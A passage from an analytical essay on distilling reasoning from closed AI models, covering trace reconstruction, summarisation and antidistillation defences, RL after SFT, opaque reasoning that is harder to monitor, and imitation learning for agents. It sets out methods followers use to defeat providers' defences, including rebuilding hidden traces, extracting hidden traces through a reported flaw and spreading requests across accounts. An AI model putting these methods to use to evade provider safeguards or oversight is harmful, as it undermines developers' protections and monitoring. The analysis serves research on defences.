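In a few cases, rebuilt traces worked better than R1's originals. With R1 as the stand-in, Qwen scored 74.4% on MATH-500 after training on rebuilt traces and 72.2% after training on the full originals. Zhang and colleagues think this is because R1's reasoning contains false starts, while the rebuilding model already has the answer and goes straight to it. The difference is 11 problems out of 500, which could be chance. Removing false starts may also deprive a student of examples of how to notice a mistake and recover from it.

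### Later attempts at reconstruction

Researchers have since tried other ways to supply the missing reasoning. *TraceForge* (2026) addresses the mismatch in style by training its rebuilding model on traces from the student's own model family. A second model classifies traces as real or rebuilt, which pushes the rebuilding model towards a style the student already uses. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) presents another method for distilling reasoning without the teacher's trace, and uses trace inversion as one of its baselines.

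*RECAST* rebuilds the reasoning without training a model for the task. Wang and colleagues give an existing model the question and the closed model's complete answer, and ask it to write out how someone might have reached that answer. Another model then cleans up the text. If the result is too short, the system prompts for more detail, which Wang and colleagues admit can encourage padding.

They ran the whole process on one MATH-500 problem with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the teacher and got a 1,297-token trace. They also produced traces from OpenAI and Google models' answers. But they didn't train a student, and they describe the run as a check that the software works. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen, without special training, to rebuild R1's reasoning, it wrote only about 1,000 tokens per problem, while R1's real traces averaged about 6,100. A stronger model might do better, but producing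 plausible reasoning is much easier than producing reasoning that improves a student.

### Anthropic's test of its own defences

The experiments with R1 and GPT-5.4 mini involve small students and single questions. Anthropic has tested how withholding reasoning affects students on agentic tasks, where leaders have more to lose. According to ai.rud.is, Section 5.1.1 of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report counts distillation as successful if the follower collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the student improves on agentic tests in coding, offensive cyber operations or biology.

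Summarising the main reasoning trace isn't enough to protect an agent's reasoning, because the agent often writes a few sentences between tool calls about what it found and what it plans to do. Starting with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic therefore summarises this text too. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, replaces passages of 50 to 500 tokens with shorter paraphrases.

Anthropic measured the effect by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from real use. The students gained clearly less on agentic coding and cyber tests when the defences were in place. Results on biology were mixed, possibly because biology tests depend more on facts, which a final answer states, than on a long series of decisions.

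This is the most direct evidence that withholding text protects a leading model's agentic skills, but it is Anthropic's assessment of its own product. Because ai.rud.is gives the direction of the effect but no scores, we can't tell whether the defences removed most of the students' gain or only a modest part of it. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. A follower might recover some of the loss by rebuilding the missing reasoning before training.

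The threshold of 10,000 transcripts is low compared with what followers collect. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to a single campaign. It also says its own distillation research found significant improvements in agentic work, coding and logical reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It isn't clear whether collecting more transcripts would make up for what the summaries leave out.

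### When the reasoning isn't text

A provider that hides a trace still has it, but a model could also reason without writing any text. Coconut, an experimental method that researchers at Meta published in 2024, does this by feeding the model's internal state back in as its next input instead of having the model pick a word. Such a teacher would produce no written trace to show, summarise or recover. A follower would have only the teacher's answers and, if the teacher was an agent, its actions.

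The earlier problem has three unusual steps, each of which the student finds one time in ten. A worked solution still shows all three, however the teacher reached them. If the teacher returns only a number, the student can use it to check its own attempts, which is useful for RL, but it still has to make about 1,000 attempts to find a correct solution.

Many outputs fall between these extremes. If the answer and the teacher's actions reveal v of the three steps, the expected number of attempts is

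$$10^{3-v}$$

An agent that goes straight to the faulty file in a large program reveals where the fault is, even if its reasoning is hidden. If its edit reveals another step, the student needs only about ten attempts to find the last one. The formula assumes that the student can recognise the right step when it finds it. It also does not account for working backwards from a known answer, which can make the search much shorter.

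Zhang and colleagues' results without summaries come closest to measuring this case. When the rebuilding model was given only problems and answers, Qwen's gain on JEEBench shrank from 8.0 points to 1.4 with the small stand-in. With R1 as the stand-in, it shrank less, from 8.8 points to 4.9. A follower with good reasoning models of its own would again lose less. But R1 reasoned in text, and both stand-ins reason much as it does. A teacher that reasoned in some other form might reach answers in ways that are hard to reconstruct in words.

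Leading developers study how much reasoning their models can do without writing it out in readable text. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described its models' capacity for this opaque reasoning as limited. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, lists opaque reasoning among the capabilities relevant to the model's risks. Claude models still write out reasoning, however, which Anthropic can then summarise.

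GPT-6 Astra is different because it writes out less of its reasoning and leaves out steps, though it still reasons in text. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Astra's system card, as Luo and colleagues quote it, describes a reduced "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning".

In a chemistry example from Luo and colleagues, Astra counts the valence electrons in a molecule by writing 48 + 18 + 36 = 102, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 first work out how much each element contributes. A reader who knows the chemistry can follow Astra's version, but a student model that doesn't has to guess where the numbers came from.

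Luo and colleagues also gave one model's reasoning to another as part of the question. Strong models used Astra's text with little loss, while weaker ones sometimes failed to give an answer that the text already contained. The text only approximates Astra's hidden reasoning, and the other models read it without training on it, so the experiment doesn't measure distillation. But it suggests that a weak student might learn less from Astra's full traces than from a wordier model's. OpenAI could still choose to publish those traces, and a strong student could probably use them, which wouldn't be possible if Astra reasoned in vectors.

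### Withholding and reinforcement learning are separate

A provider can hide a model's reasoning whether or not it trained the model with RL. The two are easy to link because hidden reasoning and large-scale RL arrived together in o1. But DeepSeek trained R1 with RL and published its reasoning. A company could also take one of DeepSeek's distilled students, which were trained without RL, and sell access to it with the reasoning hidden.

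Every row in the table that uses R1's outputs has the same teacher with the same RL training. Qwen's JEEBench score rises by 15.4 points when it trains on R1's full traces and falls by 6.7 when it trains on only the answers. The difference comes entirely from what the student gets to see, so it isn't evidence that skills learned through RL are inherently harder to distill.

The protection therefore lasts only as long as the provider chooses to withhold the reasoning. Without it, customers can't tell whether a correct answer came from sound reasoning or a lucky mistake, and their pressure could lead a provider to show more. A leader that did so would give followers much better training text, even if it used more RL than before.

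RL could also directly make reasoning harder to learn from, if it rewards a model for reaching answers in fewer tokens. The model might then learn to leave out steps that a weaker student needs, and those steps would be missing even if the traces were published. Astra's terse reasoning is consistent with this, but Luo and colleagues don't establish what caused it. It may also be terse because a more capable model needs to write less down.

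## When the follower adds reinforcement learning of its own

The experiments on hidden reasoning tested each student right after fine-tuning, but a developer that wants a competitive model would normally then run RL on the student. To train R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on worked examples, ran RL on it, and had the improved model write better examples for the next round. A follower could use a rival's outputs as the first set of examples.

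Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that defences can look stronger than they are when tests leave out the follower's later RL. All the earlier tests they know of leave it out, including the one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so the protection Anthropic measured might shrink if a follower added RL.

### Imitation, RL and both in sequence

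To see which kind of training a capable follower would choose, Javaheri and colleagues took eight open base models and trained one copy of each with RL on a set of mathematics questions. They trained another copy with SFT on a teacher's solutions to the same questions, one per question. The teacher was usually a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already gone through RL. For the five models with at most 3 billion parameters, they also trained a third copy with SFT and then RL, but they lacked the computing power to do this with larger models.

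The scores are averages over three tests: GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and the harder Minerva Math and MATH-500.

| Base model | Before training | RL | SFT | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 40.3% | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 64.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 72.6% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 14.7% | 13.5% | 21.5% |
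| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 24.3% | 19.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2% | 79.3% | 84.7% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 64.7% | 36.6% | – |

Javaheri and colleagues found that RL beat SFT on seven of the eight models. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often answers by writing Python code and then making up the code's output. RL strengthened this behavior because it produced enough correct answers. SFT removed it because the teacher's solutions contain no code. Combining RL and SFT beat either method alone on every model where they tried it.

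The table also shows how much distillation helps a follower that runs RL anyway. Adding SFT raised the final score by only 0.5 to 1.3 points for the three Qwen models, but by more than 6 points for Llama and Gemma. Llama and Gemma solved the fewest problems before training, so the pattern fits the idea that demonstrations mainly spare a model the search for its first successes. But with only five models, the difference could also come from something peculiar to the Qwen family.

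In DeepSeek's January 2025 comparison, by contrast, the distilled model did far better than the one trained by RL. The difficulty of the questions probably explains part of the difference. Demonstrations have their greatest advantage when a model almost never succeeds by itself, but Qwen2.5-7B solved 70% of the test problems before any training. At that success rate, a demonstration resembling the model's own successes provides only log₂(1/0.7), or about 0.51, bits of information, less than the 0.88 bits from a pass-or-fail score.

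DeepSeek also used about 800,000 samples, while the students here were trained on roughly 8,000 solutions. Javaheri and colleagues tried to help SFT with harder questions, several solutions per question and repeated passes through the data, but it still didn't overtake RL. Keeping only correct solutions added less than a point for two students. A third, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 42.9% with the filtered solutions, far below its 61.1% in the main comparison, a drop that Javaheri and colleagues don't explain.

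They also tested existing models built on Qwen2.5-32B, the base DeepSeek had used. DAPO, a later RL-trained model, averaged 93.6%, while R1's student averaged 91.4%. Another RL-trained model reached only 85.1%, so the quality of the RL run made more difference than the choice between RL and distillation. These tests are much easier than AIME, where R1's student had its widest lead.

### Why imitation spreads and RL concentrates

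Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question to see how training changed pass@k. RL raised pass@1 more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k more at large k. SFT followed by RL gave the best pass@1 and sometimes a higher pass@k.

Their explanation is that SFT is *mode-covering* and RL is *mode-seeking*. A mode is a cluster of likely outputs, such as all the solutions that use one method. Suppose a teacher always solves a type of problem, half the time by method A and half the time by method B. The student can't copy the teacher perfectly, and training can leave it in one of two states:

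| Student | Method A | Method B | Mistake | SFT loss | Average reward in RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 35% | 35% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Narrow | 94% | 1% | 5% | 2.33 | 0.95 |

The SFT loss is the average of −ln p over the teacher's solutions, where p is the student's probability of using the teacher's method. For the narrow student, it is half of −ln 0.94 plus half of −ln 0.01, or 2.33. SFT therefore favours the broad student, because it heavily penalises a student that almost never uses a method the teacher uses half the time. RL favours the narrow student because it rewards only correct answers.

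Now suppose that only method B can solve a problem, and that each student uses each method as often as before. The broad student succeeds in 35% of attempts and the narrow one in 1%. In a group of 16 attempts, the broad student has a 99.9% chance of at least one success, compared with 15% for the narrow student. RL would therefore have far more successes to reinforce starting from the broad student, even though that student makes more mistakes at first.

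With q for the teacher's distribution and p for the student's, SFT on sampled text approximately minimises

$$D(q \,\|\, p)=\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

This becomes very large if the student neglects something the teacher often does. Javaheri and colleagues show that RL with a bonus for varied answers minimises the reverse, D(p‖q), for an imaginary teacher that strongly prefers correct answers:

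$$q(x)\propto e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here r(x) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is the size of the bonus. The reversed measure penalises the student much more for wrong answers than for leaving out some of the correct ones. Both measures are zero when the two distributions match, so the choice between them matters only if the student can't match the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues call this explanation of their pass@k results speculative.

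An earlier workshop version, *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, proposes measuring a distilled student's pass@k at large k to estimate how far later RL could improve it. This takes a provider less compute than running the RL. If a defence lowers a student's accuracy but leaves its pass@k intact, a follower could probably restore the accuracy with RL.

### Outputs altered to spoil a student

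*Antidistillation sampling* changes a teacher's outputs so that they make bad training data. The method uses a small model in place of the unknown student to estimate which next tokens would most harm a model trained on them, then makes the teacher more likely to produce those tokens. A stronger setting harms the student more, but also makes the teacher's answers worse.

One test question gives the prices of two orders of burgers and sodas and asks what a soda costs. The unaltered teacher sets up two equations and correctly finds 90 cents. Under a strong setting, the altered teacher first gives the answer as 60 cents, later derives 45, and then starts writing instructions for a mathematics teacher.

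Javaheri and colleagues applied the method to a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the results. The scores are again averages over the three tests:

| Training text | Fall in teacher's accuracy (relative) | Student after SFT | Student after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.3% (no SFT) | 40.3% |
| Unaltered | – | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Lightly altered | 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% |
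| Moderately altered | 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Heavily altered | 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% |

Immediately after SFT, the moderate setting seems to work, since it lowers the student's score by more than 7 points. But after RL, the students trained on unaltered, lightly altered and moderately altered text score within a point of each other. Only the heavy setting does lasting harm to the student, and it also makes the teacher almost useless to customers.

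But the student trained on unaltered text ends only 0.3 points above the one with no teacher. On average, RL erased the benefit of good training text along with the harm of bad text, so there was little benefit left for a defence to block. The Minerva results alone are better evidence that the defence failed. On that benchmark, RL without a teacher reached 36.9%, while the students trained on unaltered, lightly altered and moderately altered text all scored between 39.2% and 39.4%.

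A second experiment, with Llama-3.2-3B, partly contradicts the paper's title. After SFT, the student trained on lightly altered text was 1.4 points behind the one trained on unaltered text. After RL it was 5.6 points behind (22.3% against 27.9%), and below the 24.3% that RL alone reached in the main comparison. Javaheri and colleagues accept that the defence can work in some cases, though they suggest these students may have had a worse teacher. Their stronger, practical objection is that the defence had no clear effect on the student at settings where the teacher lost less than about 10% of its accuracy, and they doubt any provider would accept losing that much.

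### Rebuilt traces after RL

Providers that return summaries instead of full reasoning rely on a defence that costs customers much less. Javaheri and colleagues tested it with a simpler form of trace rebuilding than Zhang and colleagues' method. A small open model, with no special training, wrote out the working from a summary and a final answer. They first used an open teacher, so that they could compare students trained on rebuilt traces with students trained on the originals. The student was Llama-3.2-3B:

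| Training | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces, SFT only | 33.4% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Rebuilt traces, SFT only | 24.0% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| Full traces, then RL | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Rebuilt traces, then RL | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full traces, second round of SFT and RL | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
| Rebuilt traces, second round of SFT and RL | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

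After one round of RL, the two students did about equally well on the two harder tests, and both clearly beat RL alone. On GSM8K, the student with rebuilt traces scored 12 points below the student with full traces and also below RL alone. Javaheri and colleagues leave GSM8K out of their main comparison because a follower would mostly want help with hard problems. A second round of RL on harder questions closed the gap on GSM8K but opened one of about two points on the harder tests. Rebuilt traces were therefore nearly as good as full ones, but more training didn't remove the small difference.

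The benefit came from the teacher's summaries. When the small model wrote solutions without them, training on its text gave the student no advantage after RL. Training directly on the summaries, without rebuilding, raised scores at first, but that gain disappeared after RL.

Javaheri and colleagues then used three closed models as teachers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They obtained the hidden traces of the first two through a flaw that they reported to the providers. Here too, after RL, students trained on rebuilt traces did about as well on the harder tests as students trained on the hidden originals.

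The questions were easy for the teachers, which may make summaries look like a weaker defence than they are. Claude's median trace was 175 tokens, whereas the R1 traces that Zhang and colleagues tried to rebuild averaged about 6,100. One question was how many different orders someone can eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas in. Claude's summary gives the formula and the whole calculation, 7!/(3! × 2! × 2!) = 210, which leaves almost nothing to rebuild.

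The closed models also had no advantage as teachers, so a follower could have done just as well with an open one. After RL, the student averaged 29.1% with Claude's full traces and 28.8% with GPT-5 mini's, compared with 30.5% when the teacher was the open 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Larger models and agents

Every experiment that combined distillation with RL used a student of at most 3 billion parameters and tested it on mathematics. None used a leading model as the teacher, partly for safety reasons and partly because the students were so small. Qwen2.5 students reached the same scores after RL whether they had trained on full traces, rebuilt traces or no traces, so comparing full and rebuilt traces on them was uninformative. Javaheri and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen2.5 models can improve in RL even when the rewards are meaningless. Two other models were too weak to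 test the method.

RL probably weakens defences at larger scales too, because large developers already combine SFT and RL, and a summary contains the same information whatever the student's size. A follower near the frontier also has much better models for rebuilding traces than the 3-billion-parameter model used here.

But RL can close a gap between two students only if both sometimes succeed. Suppose missing details in a trace cut a student's success rate from 50% to 25%. At either rate, at least 99% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success, so RL can easily make up the difference. If the missing details instead cut the rate from 1% to 0.1%, the share of groups with a success drops from 15% to 1.6%, and the student has far fewer groups to learn from. Withholding reasoning should therefore protect leaders best on problems that followers can barely solve, which are also where a leader's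 help is most valuable.

Javaheri and colleagues expect their result to extend to agents, because an agent's many intermediate messages and summaries give a follower more text to work with than a single answer would. But a long task offers more chances to fail, so a student that starts with a slightly lower success rate at each step may rarely finish the task and earn a reward. The combination that matters most, agents trained with RL after SFT, remains untested, because Anthropic's test of agents stopped after SFT and Javaheri and colleagues' test of RL did not include agents.

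If summaries fail, providers have few ways to protect individual answers. A researcher and a follower may ask for the same proof, and removing steps from it would hurt both. Javaheri and colleagues therefore recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, although followers can make these patterns harder to detect by spreading requests over many accounts. They also think restrictions could help in particular fields. One attempt to distill Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity skills reportedly failed because the model refused to answer cybersecurity questions.

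### Whether distillation matters less as RL grows

If a follower's own RL can make up for poor training text, it may also reduce the need for a rival's outputs. Lambert reaches a similar conclusion from his knowledge of how developers build models. In a summer 2026 reply to Ben Thompson, he argues that distillation from a rival mainly gives a model its initial reasoning behaviour before RL starts, during SFT or mid-training, a stage between initial training and SFT. He thinks distillation also explains why some Chinese models claim to be Claude, since they learned to predict text in which Claude identifies itself.

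Lambert thinks distillation now matters less because, after that first SFT, a developer still has to generate and filter more examples and run extensive RL. He also points out that Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to be a teacher for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, the strong Chinese models that set off the debate.

Lambert adds that answers without reasoning would be very hard to train on, so followers try to get the reasoning traces. The experiments with Llama partly support this, since summaries alone gave no lasting benefit. But a follower could turn the summaries into useful traces without seeing the originals, at least for easy problems.

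A follower without a teacher can still get RL started by having its model attempt each problem many times and then training it on its own successes. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* describes this fallback as workable but wasteful of compute. It may also be weak. In a control experiment by Kim and colleagues, training a model on its own correct solutions raised its accuracy by less than a point, although they did this only once and the fallback would repeat it many times.

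In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (July 2026), Thompson argues that distillation has become more important because RL has become crucial. He writes that it has given Chinese developers a big advantage in the past year, since they can use leading models as teachers "instead of having to fashion reinforcement learning environments from scratch". He also quotes the investors Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, who argue that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong base model and one near the frontier.

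Thompson's argument doesn't depend on using the strongest models during RL, so Lambert's objection that they are too expensive to use this way doesn't refute it. A leader builds environments and spends heavily on RL, and its model's outputs then contain some of the resulting skill. A follower that fine-tunes on those outputs skips part of that work, even if it doesn't use the leader's model during its own RL.

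On that reading, the two mostly disagree about how much work the follower skips. Lambert accepts that distillation is probably very useful when a follower enters a field where American developers are far ahead, citing the physics benchmark CritPt as an example. The small-model experiments support this, since distillation added 6 points for models that started out weak and about 1 for the others. But Thompson overstates the case if he means that teachers can replace environments altogether. In *Open models recap*, a podcast from the same month, Lambert reports hearing that Chinese developers had begun to buy data and environments, which they would hardly need to do if a teacher's outputs were enough.

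The word "distillation" adds to the confusion because it also covers distillation from a developer's own models. Hugging Face describes distillation as widespread in the training of 2026's leading models, but much of it is of this kind, so this doesn't necessarily support Thompson. Distillation from closed models can become less important even as distillation in general becomes more important.

### The best teacher may not be the strongest model

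Lambert's last argument is that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. If he is right, losing access to the leading models would set followers back less than it seems, since an open model might be just as good a teacher. His main evidence comes from projects that publish their training data.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, compared three open teachers by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 solutions from each. DeepSeek's R1 was stronger overall than QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the developer of Qwen, and beat it by 23 points on the science test JEEBench. Yet QwQ was the better teacher. This table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science:

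| Teacher | Student trained on code solutions | Student trained on mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0% | 30.6% |

The choice of teacher clearly matters, but these results don't show that weaker teachers are generally better. QwQ's lead over R1 was only 2 to 3 points, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, was a much worse teacher than either. After training on Phi's code solutions, the student scored 0.5% on the programming tests. QwQ and the student also come from the same model family, so QwQ's way of writing may have suited the student better.

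Guha and colleagues found that removing doubtful answers brought no clear benefit, and that 16 answers to each of a few questions worked about as well as single answers to many. Collecting several answers per question therefore helps a follower that is short of good questions, which Lambert considers the hardest thing to get. Their final model, trained by SFT on 1.2 million examples from QwQ, averaged 55.3% on 12 tests. R1's own 7-billion-parameter student averaged 42.9%, and two models that other developers had trained with RL averaged 52.9% and 51.6%. In 2025, at least for small models, better distillation data could raise scores as much as a stage of RL.

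Javaheri and colleagues also found that a seemingly better teacher could make the student worse. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% before training and 80.1% after SFT on solutions from the usual teacher, but only 54.4% after SFT on solutions from the newer Qwen3-14B. The tests cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, so some of the drop may have come from the student copying a style that was too long for the limit.

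Length is probably not the only reason another model's text can lower a student's scores. A model reasons best in the style it has practised, with its own ways of setting out steps and checking them. SFT can push it into an unfamiliar style before it has learned to reason well that way. Scores should fall more on long problems than on questions with one-word answers, because the student has to keep up the new style for longer. The underlying ability may survive, in which case a little more training could restore the scores.

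A result from the experiments with closed teachers fits this explanation. Javaheri and colleagues trained students on the same full traces from GPT-5 mini, with and without an opening marker that tells the model to start reasoning. After SFT, the student trained with the marker scored 35.0% on GSM8K and the one trained without it scored 16.2%. After RL, the scores were 47.2% and 44.3%. Most of the initial difference must have come from format, since RL on the same questions nearly removed it.

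RL could change the ranking of teachers in the same way. Guha and colleagues tested their students after SFT alone, when a familiar style matters most. A stronger teacher with an awkward style might rank lower at that stage but still prepare the student better for RL, especially on problems that the weaker teacher can't solve. A follower could also have its own model rewrite the stronger teacher's solutions before training. Rebuilding a trace does much the same thing, which may be one reason rebuilt traces worked so well for Llama, since they came from another Llama model.

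## Long tasks: what an agent's record shows and where imitation fails

Most of the experiments so far used problems that a model answers in one piece of text. A coding agent instead issues a series of commands. When it works on a customer's machine, the customer's software runs each command and sends the result back to the model. The customer can therefore log which files the agent opened, what it changed, which tests it ran and the results. The log gives the customer a record of how the agent found a fault, in addition to the repaired program.

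The log of an agent's task leaves out some of the work. Providers withhold or summarise the reasoning between an agent's steps, as they do for single answers. If the provider runs a web search or a helper agent on its own servers, the customer may get only the result. The log also contains none of the failed attempts from training, where the model learned what not to do.

### How errors build up

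Suppose a student agent takes the right step 99% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of finishing a 100-step task is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$$

If it notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 is fatal, and the chance rises to

$$0.999^{100}\approx 90\%$$

A student that can't repair errors would have to make a tenth as many of them to do as well.

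Imitation adds another problem, because a wrong step can take the student into a situation its training data doesn't cover. Someone who learns to drive only from recordings of a good driver sees only driving in the middle of the road. If they drift to the edge, they have no example of how to steer back and are more likely to make another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate their bound. Let H be the number of steps and ε the student's error rate in situations taken from the teacher's runs. If the student can lose at most one point per step, then up to a constant factor

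$$\text{points lost}\lesssim \varepsilon H^2$$

A task of H steps gives the student H chances to make an error, and each error can spoil all the steps that follow. If the student makes an error on one step in 1,000 on average and never recovers, it loses about 5 points on a 100-step task and about 19 on a 200-step task, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss.

DAgger, a method from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, corrects the student in situations it reaches itself. The student acts, an expert labels each situation with the right action, and the student retrains on the labels before acting again. They used it to teach programs to steer in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. The bound becomes

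$$\text{points lost}\lesssim \mu\,\varepsilon H$$

where ε is now the error rate in the student's own situations, and μ is the most that one wrong step can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If each error costs at most five points, the student in the example loses about half a point over 100 steps and one point over 200. The loss grows only in proportion to length, but this depends on errors being repairable. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file gains nothing from knowing what the expert would do next.

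### When plain imitation is enough

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues show that ordinary imitation can avoid it. They study imitation trained with the same loss as SFT. For a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{points lost}\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here n is the number of teacher runs, |Π| is the number of different behaviours the student could learn, and R is the range of the total score, which is 1 for a pass-or-fail task. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula. A longer run contains more steps to learn from, so with the same number of runs the error rate per step can fall as tasks get longer. The 99% in the example would then rise with length instead of staying fixed.

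Agents meet several of the conditions for this result. Developers often grade software tasks as pass or fail, and a language model uses the same weights at every step, which keeps |Π| from growing with the length of the task. But the proof also assumes that the student can reproduce the teacher's behaviour exactly, and a much smaller model probably can't. The guarantee also weakens if the teacher's behaviour is partly random, and halving the loss can then take four times as many runs instead of twice as many. Hidden reasoning could have a similar effect, because the teacher's choices will look partly random if the reasoning behind them is missing from the student's training data.

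Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, compared coding agents with the model whose runs they had been trained on, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team recorded 50 runs from each model on 10 software faults and measured the distance between the students' histories and Claude's at every turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. This shows that imitation left the students in situations that their training data covered less and less well. It doesn't prove that they were failing, because two good programmers can also take different routes.

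For a student that makes more errors than its teacher, recovery is therefore the most valuable thing to learn on long tasks.

### Whether successful runs teach recovery

Developers usually discard the teacher's failed runs before SFT, and the better the teacher, the fewer mistakes remain in the successful ones. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, tested whether this matters. They took tasks that four teachers had all solved, and trained students on 8,100 successful runs from each teacher. They then tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands:

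| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per run | Qwen3-8B student | Qwen3-32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The best-performing agent produced the weakest student. Explicit repairs can't have contributed much to the score of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, though DeepSeek's longer runs might have contained more mistakes and repairs to learn from. When Yang and colleagues kept only the 1,700 tasks on which no teacher's run contained an error message, that student still scored 19.1%, a loss of only 1.5 points, with about a fifth as many runs.

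Yang and colleagues think the students learned from DeepSeek's habit of checking. DeepSeek had already looked at the relevant file or folder in 13.4% of its actions, compared with 2.5% for Claude. When they excluded all such checks from training, the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, though this also removed about 40% of the turns. In a fairer test that removed equal amounts of text, leaving out the relevant checks gave 17.2% and leaving out random turns gave 19.1%. That difference is fewer than two tasks out of 89, which is weak evidence for a plausible explanation.

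If it is right, successful runs teach part of recovery, because an agent that checks its work notices errors sooner. But they don't show how to get out of a bad situation. Failed runs may help with that. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 2,500 failed DeepSeek runs scored 16.1%, slightly above the student trained on 8,100 successful Claude runs. The 8-billion-parameter student scored only 3.5% after training on the same failures.

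These results also suggest how a leader's skill could become harder to copy even if no one withholds anything. A strong agent can go straight to the solution in four turns, but a weaker student that imitates it skips checks the student still needs.

### Scoring the student's own steps

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models, with a score for every token in place of a corrected action:

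1. The student attempts a task, and the training program stores the probability p that the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads the attempt. In a single pass, without writing anything, it computes its own probability q for each of those tokens.
3. Each token gets the score log q − log p. If the student gave the equals sign in "33 + 19 =" a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 8%, the score is ln(0.08/0.60), or about −2.
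4. The program makes tokens with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less so.
5. The adjusted student makes new attempts, so the teacher always scores situations that the student currently reaches.

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's scores penalise the phrases that begin the wrong approach, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it.

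Thinking Machines Lab started with a student model that had reached 60% on AIME'24 through SFT. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% in about 150 training steps, using 77,000 prompts. The lab estimated that SFT would need well over a million additional prompts to achieve the same gain. It also estimated that on-policy distillation uses 9 to 30 times less compute, depending on whether the compute needed to generate the teacher's examples is counted. The lab also cites the Qwen developers' comparison, in which RL raised a student's score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

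In another experiment, the lab trained a model by RL for 70 steps and then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in under 10 steps. So a skill learned through RL takes very little training to transfer if the student has the teacher's probabilities. However, these results are all in mathematics, with a teacher and student from the same model family.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence*, tested the method on agents using SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software faults, and BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that require searching. The Qwen3.5 student had 9 billion parameters and its teacher 27 billion, while the Qwen3 student had 8 billion and its teacher 30 billion.

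| Training | Qwen3.5, SWE-bench | Qwen3.5, BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None further | 53.2% | 42.5% | 10.8% |
| SFT on teacher's successful runs | 54.7% | 46.1% | 17.6% |
| Teacher scores one student turn within the teacher's runs | 53.7% | 45.9% | 17.1% |
| Teacher scores one turn of the student's own runs | 57.7% | 47.1% | 20.3% |
| Hou and colleagues' method | 59.5% | 49.6% | 23.0% |
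| (Teacher) | 67.2% | 57.8% | 43.0% |

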